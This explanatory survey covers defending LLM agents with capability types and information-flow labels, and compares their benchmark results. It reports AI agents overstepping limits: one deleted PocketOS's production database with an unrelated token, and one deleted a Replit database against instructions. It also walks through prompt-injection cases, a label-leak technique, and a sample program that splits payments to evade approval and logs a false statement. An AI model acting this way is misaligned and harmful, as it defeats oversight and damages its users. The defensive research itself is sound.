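Odersky and colleagues give an example in which an agent compares confidential contracts and summarizes the changes. A person writes a short Scala object that lists the resources the agent may use, which are a database of the contracts and one file for the summary. The agent also gets a function that compares two texts and one that asks a separate model for a summary. The aim is to verify, without reading the agent's code, that it "performs these steps and no others". The interface can establish only that the agent does nothing outside the listed resources.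 A program that skipped some of the steps, for example by ignoring half the contracts or writing an empty summary, would also compile.

Reading an interface is a good way to spot rights that are too broad. TACIT's banking test includes a function that begins `sendMoney(recipient: String, amount: Double, ...)`. A reviewer can see at once that this function lets code send any sum to anyone, and can ask for a narrower one, such as the earlier `payAcme.pay(amount)`.

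Other dangers don't show in the signatures. Three examples come from TACIT's own library:

- **Overwriting protected files.** The function `writeClassified` accepts only wrapped text, which sounds safe. But the agent can wrap any text it likes, so it can replace the list of keys that may log in to the machine. The copy of the documentation on Glama warns that the wrapper protects confidentiality and not integrity, and that operators have to turn such writes off themselves.
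- **Sending secrets to a chosen host.** A newer function, `httpPostClassified`, sends wrapped text to a permitted host and wraps the reply. If the operator has set no host limit, the agent decides which hosts are permitted. By the documented rules, its program could name a stranger's server, post the bank key there and still compile. The library that Odersky and colleagues list in their paper didn't include this function.
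- **Choosing the trusted model.** The function `chat` sends secrets to whatever model address is in the server's settings. If the operator enters the address of a cloud provider, the secrets go there, and no type changes.

A reviewer of TACIT therefore has to read the server's settings and the documentation as well as the signatures. Signatures are not enough in ELBA either, because `Trusted Bib` means "from DBLP" only if the library hides the constructor and `dblpFetchBib` contacts DBLP. LACUNA may have no separate interface to read, so the reviewer has to work out which imports, top-level definitions and other names are in scope at each hole, including holes that appear only during the run.

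The reviewer also relies on the software to enforce the limits stated in the interface. In March 2026, according to lampepfl, TACIT searched the agent's code for forbidden text patterns and did not yet use the compiler's safe mode. By October, it had safe mode on by default and still ran the pattern search. A reviewer could not have seen this difference from the signatures.

Programmers may already review code this way. *Type signatures as the human-AI contract*, a Scala forum post about a year of programming with AI, reports that people read signatures carefully and skim the code beneath them. That is one person's impression, and neither the EPFL researchers nor Zhou and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice flaws like those in TACIT's library.

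Writing an interface takes little work once the shared library exists. Odersky and colleagues wrote interfaces of a few hundred lines each for customer service at an airline and a shop, and they suggest that agents could draft such interfaces for people to review before the agent starts work. If the agent will run only a single ten-line program, reading the program is quicker than reading the interface, and the reviewer learns more from it. Reviewing the interface saves effort when hundreds of programs run under it, but then any of them can use a flaw that the reviewer misses.

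## How can an agent system track where its data came from?

A program that is allowed to read a confidential file and send messages can leak the file, so TACIT wraps confidential data. The invoice program has a similar problem with incoming data. Suppose an email says that Acme has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent is allowed to read email and pay Acme's invoices, so a program that pays into the new account stays within its permissions, even if a thief wrote the email.

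*Information-flow labels* address both problems. A label is a mark on data that records who may see it or which sources influenced it. The software that runs the program carries labels from inputs to results and checks them before any operation that affects anything outside the program.

### Combining labels

A *confidentiality* label records who may read a piece of data, and an *integrity* label records who could have influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, show how to represent both as sets of people. If a program computes a result from x and y, the result's labels are

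readers = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

When a program combines two pieces of data, someone may see the result only if they may see both inputs, and anyone who could have changed either input could have changed the result. Both rules for combining labels are examples of a *join*, written ⊔. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. Many systems use only two levels for secrecy (public and secret) and two for trust (trusted and untrusted). In these systems, anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted.

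Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for tool calls. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires that the request and all its arguments be trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents. Here is how the rules apply to Acme's invoice:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Order list | Finance team | Trusted |
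| Account number | Email | Finance team, email's sender | Untrusted |
| Payment details | Both of the above | Finance team | Untrusted |

The software blocks the payment because the account number is untrusted. It also blocks sending the payment details back to the email's sender for confirmation, because the sender isn't allowed to see the amount. The labels don't show whether the account number is correct, so the software would also block the payment if the change of bank were genuine.

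### Labelling a whole conversation

Labels are harder to track through a language model, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input shaped an answer. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, therefore labels each answer with the join of all the labels in the conversation, so after the model reads one untrusted email, all its later requests are untrusted.

This is safe but very restrictive. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. A basic agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

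FIDES recovers some of this loss by hiding data. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the model makes these requests, slightly simplified:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm("Summarize these", #read_emails_0)
send_message(to=colleague, message=#query_llm_0)
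```

The second request goes to a separate model that has no tools. The main model never sees the emails, so they cannot influence its choice of recipient. The emails can still distort the summary, so the developer needs a looser rule that allows untrusted text in a message's body.

With FIDES's checks on, GPT-4o completed 52.5% of the banking tasks. Many of the tasks it failed required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the labels are designed to prevent. No attack succeeded in any of the four settings, after the researchers excluded three that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

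### CaMeL's two models

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the models more strictly. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe a privileged model that turns the user's request into a plan and a quarantined model that processes untrusted content and returns it in a fixed format. An interpreter runs the plan as a program. It attaches a record of origin and access rights to each value and checks a policy before every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities, but they are information-flow labels, not object capabilities.

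The privileged model writes the program before the agent reads the untrusted content, so that content can't add steps to the program. The drawback, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that the agent can't choose new steps in response to what it reads.

Labels on values also miss some leaks. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that contacts a server n times, where n is secret. Each request is harmless, but anyone who reads the server's log can count the requests and learn n.

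### A leak through code that does not run

A program can leak a secret even through a line that it skips. Suppose that `balance` is secret and the interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it:

```python
rich = True
low = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is 50,000, `low` becomes `False` and secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` is still `True` and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is 500, the program skips the third line, so `low` stays public. The fourth line sets `rich` to `False`, and no email goes out. The stranger learns whether the balance exceeds 10,000, although every label check passes.

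J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports one in CaMeL's interpreter. It also reports that CaMeL retries failed programs in an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, prevents the first leak with a *program-counter label*, the join of the labels of all the conditions that led to the current line. Variables never change, but the conversation with the model does. The interpreter stops any program that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Programs can also work on a temporary copy of the conversation or clear it, so a developer can build CaMeL's separation of models in ordinary code.

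Garby and colleagues proved that LLMbda satisfies a form of *noninterference*. Write x ~ₙ y if x and y look the same to an observer who may see only data with labels up to n. If the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the theorem says that for every program P,

if x ~ₙ y and both runs finish, then P(x) ~ₙ P(y).

Real models answer randomly, so the full theorem compares probabilities. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the distributions of what the observer sees differ by at most (d₁ + d₂)/2. A run counts as unfinished if the label checks stop it. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually runs the agents.

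FIDES gives a weaker guarantee than full noninterference. It restricts secret data in tool calls, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because they considered full noninterference too restrictive for practical agents.

### LIO's floating label

Zhou and colleagues didn't write their own label tracker for ELBA. They used LIO, an established Haskell library that keeps one *current label* for a whole computation. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) gives its two main rules:

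- Reading data labelled ℓ changes the current label from L to L ⊔ ℓ.
- Writing to a place labelled ℓ is allowed only if L ⊑ ℓ.

A developer can also set a *clearance*, an upper limit on the current label (*Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, 2012). A program then can't read anything that would raise its label above the limit.

The current label normally only rises. Once the invoice program reads the email about Acme's new bank, it can no longer make any payments, even to accounts listed in the company's supplier register. This problem is called *label creep*, and it gets worse the longer a program runs.

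LIO's function `toLabeled` limits it by running part of a program separately:

```haskell
note <- toLabeled untrusted (do
  email <- readEmail
  summarize email)
pay registeredAccount 100
```

The current label rises inside the block and returns to its earlier value afterward, so the payment can go ahead. The summary comes back in a wrapper labelled `untrusted`, and opening it would raise the current label again. According to *Dynamic IFC Theorems for Free!* (2020), this works only if the current label at the end of the block is no higher than the one the programmer stated.

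An ELBA agent can start a sub-agent inside such a block. This has much the same effect as using CaMeL's quarantined model, except that the sub-agent can still make any tool call that its current label permits.

### ELBA's worst-case test

Zhou and colleagues first ran the standard attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite. All four models they tested resisted every attack even with the label policies off, so the benchmark could not show whether the policies improved security. They then simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing the attack's marker, the software deleted the sub-agent's task and left only the attacker's text as its prompt.

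The suite has 21 user tasks and 5 attacks, which make 105 pairs. Seven runs of each pair gave 735 trials per model:

| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

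With the policies on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo counted 29 trials as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address, but the researchers checked each one and found no violation. This is better evidence for labels than the standard benchmark gives, because it doesn't depend on the models' ability to recognize an attack.

The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%, depending on the model, because some legitimate tasks need flows that the policies forbid. CaMeL lost even more, completing 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks with policies on and no attacks, compared with 8 to 10 for ELBA. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because its agents call the model again after reading data.

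### TACIT and CaMeL on AgentDojo

Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on all four AgentDojo suites and compared it with CaMeL's published results for the same two models. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed:

| Suite | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Workspace | 53.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 52.9 |
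| Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

The researchers describe TACIT's results as comparable to CaMeL's, which is fair for banking. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT scored 28.5 percentage points lower than CaMeL on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL almost completely failed the travel tasks, so an average over the four suites would make TACIT compare better with CaMeL than it does on most of them.

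Each system let through one attack according to AgentDojo's scoring. In TACIT's case, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the answer included the other hotel's name. The policy allows an agent to show public reviews to its user, so this was a flaw in the scoring and not in TACIT.

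The remaining attacks failed, but the comparison doesn't include the same models without protection. TACIT's `sendMoney` accepts any recipient, so its types would not have stopped an agent from paying an attacker. The models' own resistance probably explains much of the banking result.

### Labels on data or capabilities in code?

TACIT's compiler treats the account number from the Acme email as an ordinary string, just like one from the supplier register, whereas a label would distinguish them. A developer can get the same protection from types by making the payment function accept only a special account type that the register alone can produce, as ELBA's bibliography library does with `Trusted Bib`. This works well for a single approved source, but labels are more convenient when a program combines data from many sources.

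Capabilities work better than labels for protecting secrets, because the compiler rejects a program that would leak data held in TACIT's `Classified` wrapper before the program runs. A label checker works at run time, so it may stop a program halfway. Odersky and colleagues also say that CaMeL supports only a subset of Python, without user-defined or recursive functions, while TACIT's agents can use most of Scala.

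They also argue that run-time tracking has a structural gap, because a value loses its label when it enters a model's context as text. Suppose an agent prints a secret key and then writes it into its next program. An interpreter that tracks only its own variables treats the key as a new string. TACIT avoids this by never showing the agent the key. The argument applies to CaMeL but not to FIDES or LLMbda, which label the conversation itself. Labeling the conversation causes label creep instead, because everything the model writes afterward carries the key's label.

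Label creep even affects retries. If a program fails after reading untrusted data, its error message is untrusted, and so is any corrected program the model writes after seeing the message. Garby and colleagues avoid this in Randori, their LLMbda agent. The model first tests its program on an artificial bank with harmless data, and only the finished program runs on the real bank.

### Removing a label on purpose

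Most useful agents need a way to lower a label. Making secret data public is called *declassification*, and treating untrusted data as trusted is called *endorsement*. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) distinguishes two ways to declassify. A system can relabel the data everywhere, or it can release one copy through a special operation and leave the original secret. The second is easier to review because each release appears in the code.

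Endorsing a small answer is safer than endorsing a long text. If a quarantined model sorts an email into one of four categories, the attacker controls at most two bits of the result, too few for a hidden instruction. In the Acme case, the program could check only whether the account number in the email matches the one in the register, and endorse the yes or no. If the answer is no, it could alert the finance team and make no payment.

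However, the number of bits is a poor measure of possible harm. If the program asks a quarantined model whether an email approves an invoice, the one-bit answer lets the email's author decide whether the company pays.

LLMbda programs endorse data with an explicit `endorse` operation. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot be used to leak secrets. They tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with three models. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL with its policies on completed 18. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

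That success rate overstates how much the labels helped. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack would have failed without them, because it needed a step that the program for the user's task would never contain. Both successful attacks came from the same combination. The user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent's program endorsed the file's contents and paid the attacker, much as an agent could do with the email about Acme.

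Randori's model writes the `endorse` operations itself, before the program reads any untrusted data, so a prompt injection in that data can't add one. But the model can still endorse too much, so a reviewer has to read the endorsements in each program unless the developer forbids them. Without `endorse`, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

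## How well do language models write code in these languages?

When a type checker rejects a program, the model has to write one that compiles before it can complete the user's task. A model may struggle to do this because it writes the language poorly, or because its code fails the effect and capability checks. Even a model whose code passes the checks may complete fewer tasks than it would with ordinary tool calls.

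### Functional languages without a compiler

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 721 programming puzzles from LeetCode. GPT-5 had one attempt at each puzzle, with reasoning turned off and no access to a compiler.

| Outcome | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 42.3% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Did not compile | 24.3% | 13.7% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
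| Failed a test | 32.6% | 33.4% | 32.4% | 27.5% |
| Ran too long | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 6.8% |

GPT-5's programs failed tests about equally often in the three functional languages. Haskell scored 16 points below Scala almost entirely because more of the Haskell programs did not compile.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Haskell and OCaml. LeetCode has no starter code for them, so the researchers generated it from the Python versions. Solutions to LeetCode puzzles are also posted online, presumably more often in Java than in Haskell, so GPT-5 may have reproduced some of the Java answers from its training data.

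Lang and colleagues also found imperative patterns, such as changing variables in place, in 94% of GPT-5's Scala programs and 88% of its Haskell programs, though they used a crude keyword search. These patterns matter for capability checks. A function that changes a variable defined outside it isn't pure, so TACIT would not let an agent apply it to a wrapped secret.

### With a compiler's errors to work from

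Models do much better when they can see the errors. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, gave GPT-5 56 exercises in Idris, a rare functional language whose types can depend on values. They then tried several kinds of help on the exercises it had failed:

| Help | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22 (39%) |
| Failed tests, up to five rounds | 27 (48%) |
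| A manual of common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 (54%) |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 (61%) |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 (96%) |

On the hardest exercises, the model spent most rounds fixing compiler errors, then needed few more to pass the tests. In one exercise, its first answer used syntax and library functions that Idris doesn't have, and the model took five rounds to produce a working program.

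Without help, GPT-5 solved 45 of the 50 exercises that also exist in Python. The Idris score of 54 isn't directly comparable, because the model could see which tests failed and keep trying until it passed them. An agent that writes a program to pay invoices also gets compiler errors, but it usually has no ready-made tests.

Weaker models benefit from a compiler too. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) let 16 models of at most 70 billion parameters correct their C programs for up to five rounds. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers didn't test whether the programs gave the right results. A single round of repair may achieve little. When Lang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to fix its OCaml programs once, the number of correct programs rose only from 376 to 396.

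In a small test from February 2026, ten models each tried to solve ten puzzle parts from Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, in 12 languages. They could run their programs before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 120 parts right with their first answers, even with extended reasoning turned off. All ten models had perfect scores in Python, but only seven did in Haskell and four in OCaml. In a stricter version of the test, the two Claude models scored 93 and 91 out of 120, with perfect scores in nine languages. These were single runs on a few short puzzles, so small differences mean little.

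One of the 12 languages was ReScript, a typed language that compiles to JavaScript. Its `%raw` escape hatch inserts JavaScript that the compiler doesn't check. In one run, the model Kimi K2.5 put entire solutions inside `%raw`. After the tester added a 150-line ReScript guide to the prompt, seven of the ten models finished the puzzles, up from two, and none used `%raw`. A model is more likely to use escape hatches in a language it writes poorly, so a developer should both ban them and supply a guide.

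The forum post *Benchmarking Haskell LLM proficiency with AOC puzzles* concludes that models handle even niche languages "just fine". Its author had expected them to do better in popular languages and in typed ones.

Models from late 2026 have been tested in Kotlin, a common typed language without effect types. On the benchmark that Kotlin (2026) updated in November, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 75.3% of realistic engineering tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 70.7%. Current agents therefore still fail many realistic tasks in a typed language, but the benchmark doesn't include the same tasks in other languages, so it can't show whether the types cause the failures.

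### Languages that models have hardly seen

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on 227 hard tasks translated into nine languages. The models solved 59% to 89% of the tasks in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in less common languages such as Haskell, and at most 1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models had seen almost no code in them. According to the paper, GitHub had about 21.5 million public repositories in Python in July 2025, 155,000 in Haskell, 2,900 in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit.

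Further training on public Gleam and MoonBit code raised the scores to about 15%. This training works best on a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, so the researchers trained the base model on the new language. They then added the difference in weights between the original base model and its instruction-following version, which raised the scores above 25%. A company with its own capability-safe language could do the same with an open-weight model.

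More recent agents can work out an unfamiliar language while using it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents in four deliberately strange languages. On average, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7%.

The two strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language directly. For Brainfuck, which has a handful of one-character commands, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. When the researchers forbade this, Opus solved 27 of the 80 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. An agent confined by TACIT may not have this option, since the project recommends turning off the agent's shell. A developer could give it a separate Python sandbox with no access to files or the network.

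Scala is much better known than these languages, but its capture checking is experimental and rare in training data. Odersky and colleagues argue that models can learn it from a prompt and a few examples, because the annotations are short and the patterns are repetitive.

### Do the programs pass the capability checks?

Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Depending on the model and the setting, 0.32% to 7.93% of the Scala programs failed to compile at first, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. The recurring mistakes included ordinary Scala errors, such as mishandling missing values and leaving dollar signs unescaped in text.

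These low rates are weak evidence that models can write capability types, because the programs mostly called prepared functions such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, which an agent can use without writing a capture set.

TACIT's safety test was more demanding, because some of its tasks required the agent to process wrapped secrets with pure functions. With the secrets wrapped, Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the 120 trials with planted instructions, and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90%. With the secrets in plain text, Sonnet completed 83.3% and MiniMax 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup lowered Sonnet's plain-text score, since Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. Even so, the wrapper didn't prevent either model from doing the work.

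*LACUNA* reports more rejections. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for research questions and 22.4% of those it wrote for shop customers. It rejected 3.2% of the shop programs written by the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 89% of the programs that model wrote for a telecom company's customer service. These figures include every kind of compile error, such as a misspelled name or a result of the wrong type.

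Rust, a widely used language with strict ownership rules, offers a comparison. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that ownership and lifetimes, the subject of Rust's most distinctive rules, accounted for only 16.7% of the compile errors in model-written Rust.

### Does the requirement lower task success?

Both EPFL teams compared their systems with agents that made ordinary tool calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

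| System and model | Tasks | Tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | Shop | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | Airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | Shop | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | Shop | 74.6 | 75.5 |
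| LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Airline | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Shop | 80.9 | 58.8 |
| LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | All customer service | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | All customer service | 33.2 | 29.1 |

TACIT's agents did slightly better than the tool-calling agents in customer service. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real software issues from GitHub, so the drop there is five issues, too few to mean much. *LACUNA* describes its result with DeepSeek as "on par" with tool calling, but 76% is 14 points below 90%, and the gap in the shop is 22 points.

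Reasoning may explain part of the difference. LACUNA's customer-service agents ran with reasoning turned off, and writing a whole program probably takes more planning than making a single tool call. On AgentDojo, where both systems used the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, LACUNA scored higher than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, so typed holes are unlikely to be the main problem. The researchers suspect that models have seen too little Scala compared with Python.

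Rejection rates don't explain the losses well. In the shop, only 3.2% of Flash-Lite's programs were rejected, yet its task completion rate was 8.7 points lower than with tool calls. In telecom, 89% were rejected, but its completion rate was only 0.9 points lower because it completed few of those tasks with either method.

Neither comparison shows how the types alone affect performance, because the agents also switched from tool calls to writing programs. Odersky and colleagues attribute TACIT's gains to structured results and compiler errors, but some of the gains may come from writing programs. A better test would compare typed Scala with Python programs that call the same functions.

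The models in these experiments are also no longer current. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, another selection of GitHub issues, had reached 97% by September 2026. Stronger models would probably complete more tasks with both methods, but the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### Using an interface and designing one

The models in the TACIT and LACUNA tests worked with existing functions. An agent can call `payAcme.pay(100)` without understanding capture sets, but the programmer who writes the library behind `payAcme` has to decide what each object may hold and which operations to leave out. The compiler will often reject a program in which an agent calls a function wrongly, but it will accept a library that exposes a function agents shouldn't have.

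Sharma and colleagues found that a prepared library can greatly help a weaker model. They first gave smaller agents written advice based on the strongest agents' methods, then a library of helper code that contained no solutions. In Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems on its own, 12 with the advice and 64 with the library. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, 8 and 53 respectively. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. A developer could therefore have experts or a strong model write the capability library and let a cheaper model use it, but the cheaper model still needs a minimum level of skill.

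Older models had trouble with the kind of work language designers do. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o, the homework from a university OCaml course. All nine did worse on assignments about programming-language theory, such as writing a type checker, than on basic programming.

### A new language for agents?

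If models can learn unfamiliar languages, developers don't have to add capability checks to an old one. In *A Language For Agents* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher argues for new languages. He agrees that agents do much better in languages they have seen in training, but he finds that tools and stability matter too. In his experience, agents work well enough in Zig, a rare and fast-changing language, if he points them to the right documentation, but they struggle with the much more common Swift because its build tools are awkward.

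Ronacher's main argument is that code now takes little effort to write. A new language has few libraries, but an agent can port the missing ones, as his did when it wrote an Ethernet driver in JavaScript. To save typing, many existing languages let programmers leave out information such as types. He thinks that now that agents produce more code, it is worth writing more if that makes the code easier to review.

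Odersky and colleagues are more skeptical of a special language for agents. They argue that people must still be able to read and edit the code, and that agents need human-written examples to learn from. A new language would also need a large investment to match the support that popular languages already have. Ronacher's evidence is his own experience, but he points out that designers can now measure how well agents do with a language.

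One of his experiments puts effects into function signatures. In his notation, the invoice function might begin like this:

```
fn payInvoices(orders: []Order) -> Summary
    needs { files, bank }
```

If an agent adds a line that reads the clock, the tools warn that `time` is missing from the function's list of effects. The code formatter then adds `time` to that function and to every function that calls it, which removes the tedious edits that made programmers dislike Java's checked exceptions. A reviewer can see each new effect in the changed signatures, and tests can supply a fixed time in place of the real clock. But the formatter would also add `network`, so the lists don't limit what the code may do unless a developer keeps the outermost function's list fixed and makes a missing effect an error.

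## What harm can an agent do within its permissions?

An agent could replace the invoice program with the one below, and it would still satisfy both the manifest and the effect type `{ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay}`:

```python
for invoice in read_folder("/work/invoices"):
    for part in split(invoice.amount, 4900):
        pay(invoice.supplier, part)
write("/work/payments.log", "All invoices matched an order.")
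```

Without the `if` line, the program pays every invoice in the folder, including forgeries and duplicates. If the bank asks a manager to confirm every payment above 5,000 euros, the function `split` avoids that check by turning a 12,000-euro bill into payments of 4,900, 4,900 and 2,200. The last line replaces the payment log with a false statement. In the capability version, the `log` object can only add lines, so the program could not erase the old entries, but it could still add the false statement.

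Odersky and colleagues write that a prompt injection can cause real harm only by sending private data to an unauthorized destination or by triggering a capability the agent didn't have. But a forged invoice can cause harm without doing either, by leading the agent to make a payment it is permitted to make. A narrower payment capability would have excluded that payment, but the protection would then come from the developer who defined the capability well, since the type checker only enforces the definition.

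### Five kinds of misuse

| Kind | Example | What a check would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | Pays Acme's bill into a stranger's account | The approved accounts |
| Wrong sequence | Pays first and looks for the order afterward | What the program has already done |
| Wrong quantity | Pays twice, or splits a large payment | Past payments and running totals |
| Wrong content | Logs a payment that the bank refused | Whether the text is true |
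| Wrong purpose | Pays the invoices when the user wanted a list of them | What the user wanted |

Software can check the first three if someone supplies the facts. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove guarantees for the software around an agent while assuming that the model may request any action at all. Their method covers properties that a developer can express in terms of actions, their arguments and the software's state. For payments a₁, …, aₙ and a budget B, such properties include

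approved(aᵢ) for every i, and amount(a₁) + … + amount(aₙ) ≤ B.

Ordering rules like those in ETAS also fit this form. Rules about content fit it only partly. A library can write each log entry itself from the bank's receipt, but it can't check whether a summary is fair.

*SkillScope* (2026) defines excess privilege relative to a task, because the same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. A list of payments, for example, does not show what the user wanted. Tan and colleagues cite a Codex agent assigned to review a code change without altering anything. It left the repository unchanged but generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository.

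A fraudulent invoice can belong in either the first or the last row. If it names an unknown account, the argument is wrong, and checking it against a list of known accounts will catch it. If a real supplier bills for goods it never delivered, the payee, amount and order number are all correct, so checking them won't reveal the fraud.

Companies made such mistakes long before they had agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* that Trustmi, which sells software to prevent them, analyzed $240 billion in business payments over one year and found errors in $1 of every $48. Duplicates made up about half of the affected value. Trustmi has an interest in reporting a high total, but the breakdown is useful because it shows that errors in quantity far outweighed payments to the wrong business.

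Agents often break written rules when nothing enforces them. In *NOMOS* (2026), a model with 26 billion parameters violated the policy in 36.8% of the tool calls that changed something, even under a lenient reading of the rule on confirmation, and the tools still carried out the violating calls.

### Three incidents

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential failed. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but it also allowed the agent to delete the production volume.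 A single request removed the database and its backups.

Narrower permissions would have prevented this, but Crane could not easily have chosen them. He writes that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that "the path of least resistance" produced one with too much access. The Daily WTF adds that even the narrowest token allows every action within one environment, so a token for changing production domains could also delete production data. Crane needed a token limited to domain operations. Keeping the agent out of files unrelated to its task would also have prevented the deletion, since nobody had deliberately given it the token. Railway later recovered the data and now delays deletions made this way by 48 hours so users can undo them.

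In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet and often sent small gifts to strangers who begged online, gave away all its tokens by mistake. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's owner, who writes as pashpashpash, explains that a crash had wiped the agent's conversation, including the record that it already held 52 million tokens. The agent bought about $300 worth for a stranger, checked its balance, treated the whole amount as the new purchase and sent everything. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000.

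Removing the right to send tokens would have prevented the loss but also ended the gifts. A limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed the gift and blocked the mistake. To enforce it, the wallet's software would need the token's price from a source the agent can't influence.

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. Read-only access would have enforced that instruction. Replit now lets its agent read production data only through a read-only copy.

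### Putting a condition in a type

The $500 limit is a condition on an argument, and some type systems can express it. A *refinement type* has the form

{x : T | φ(x)}

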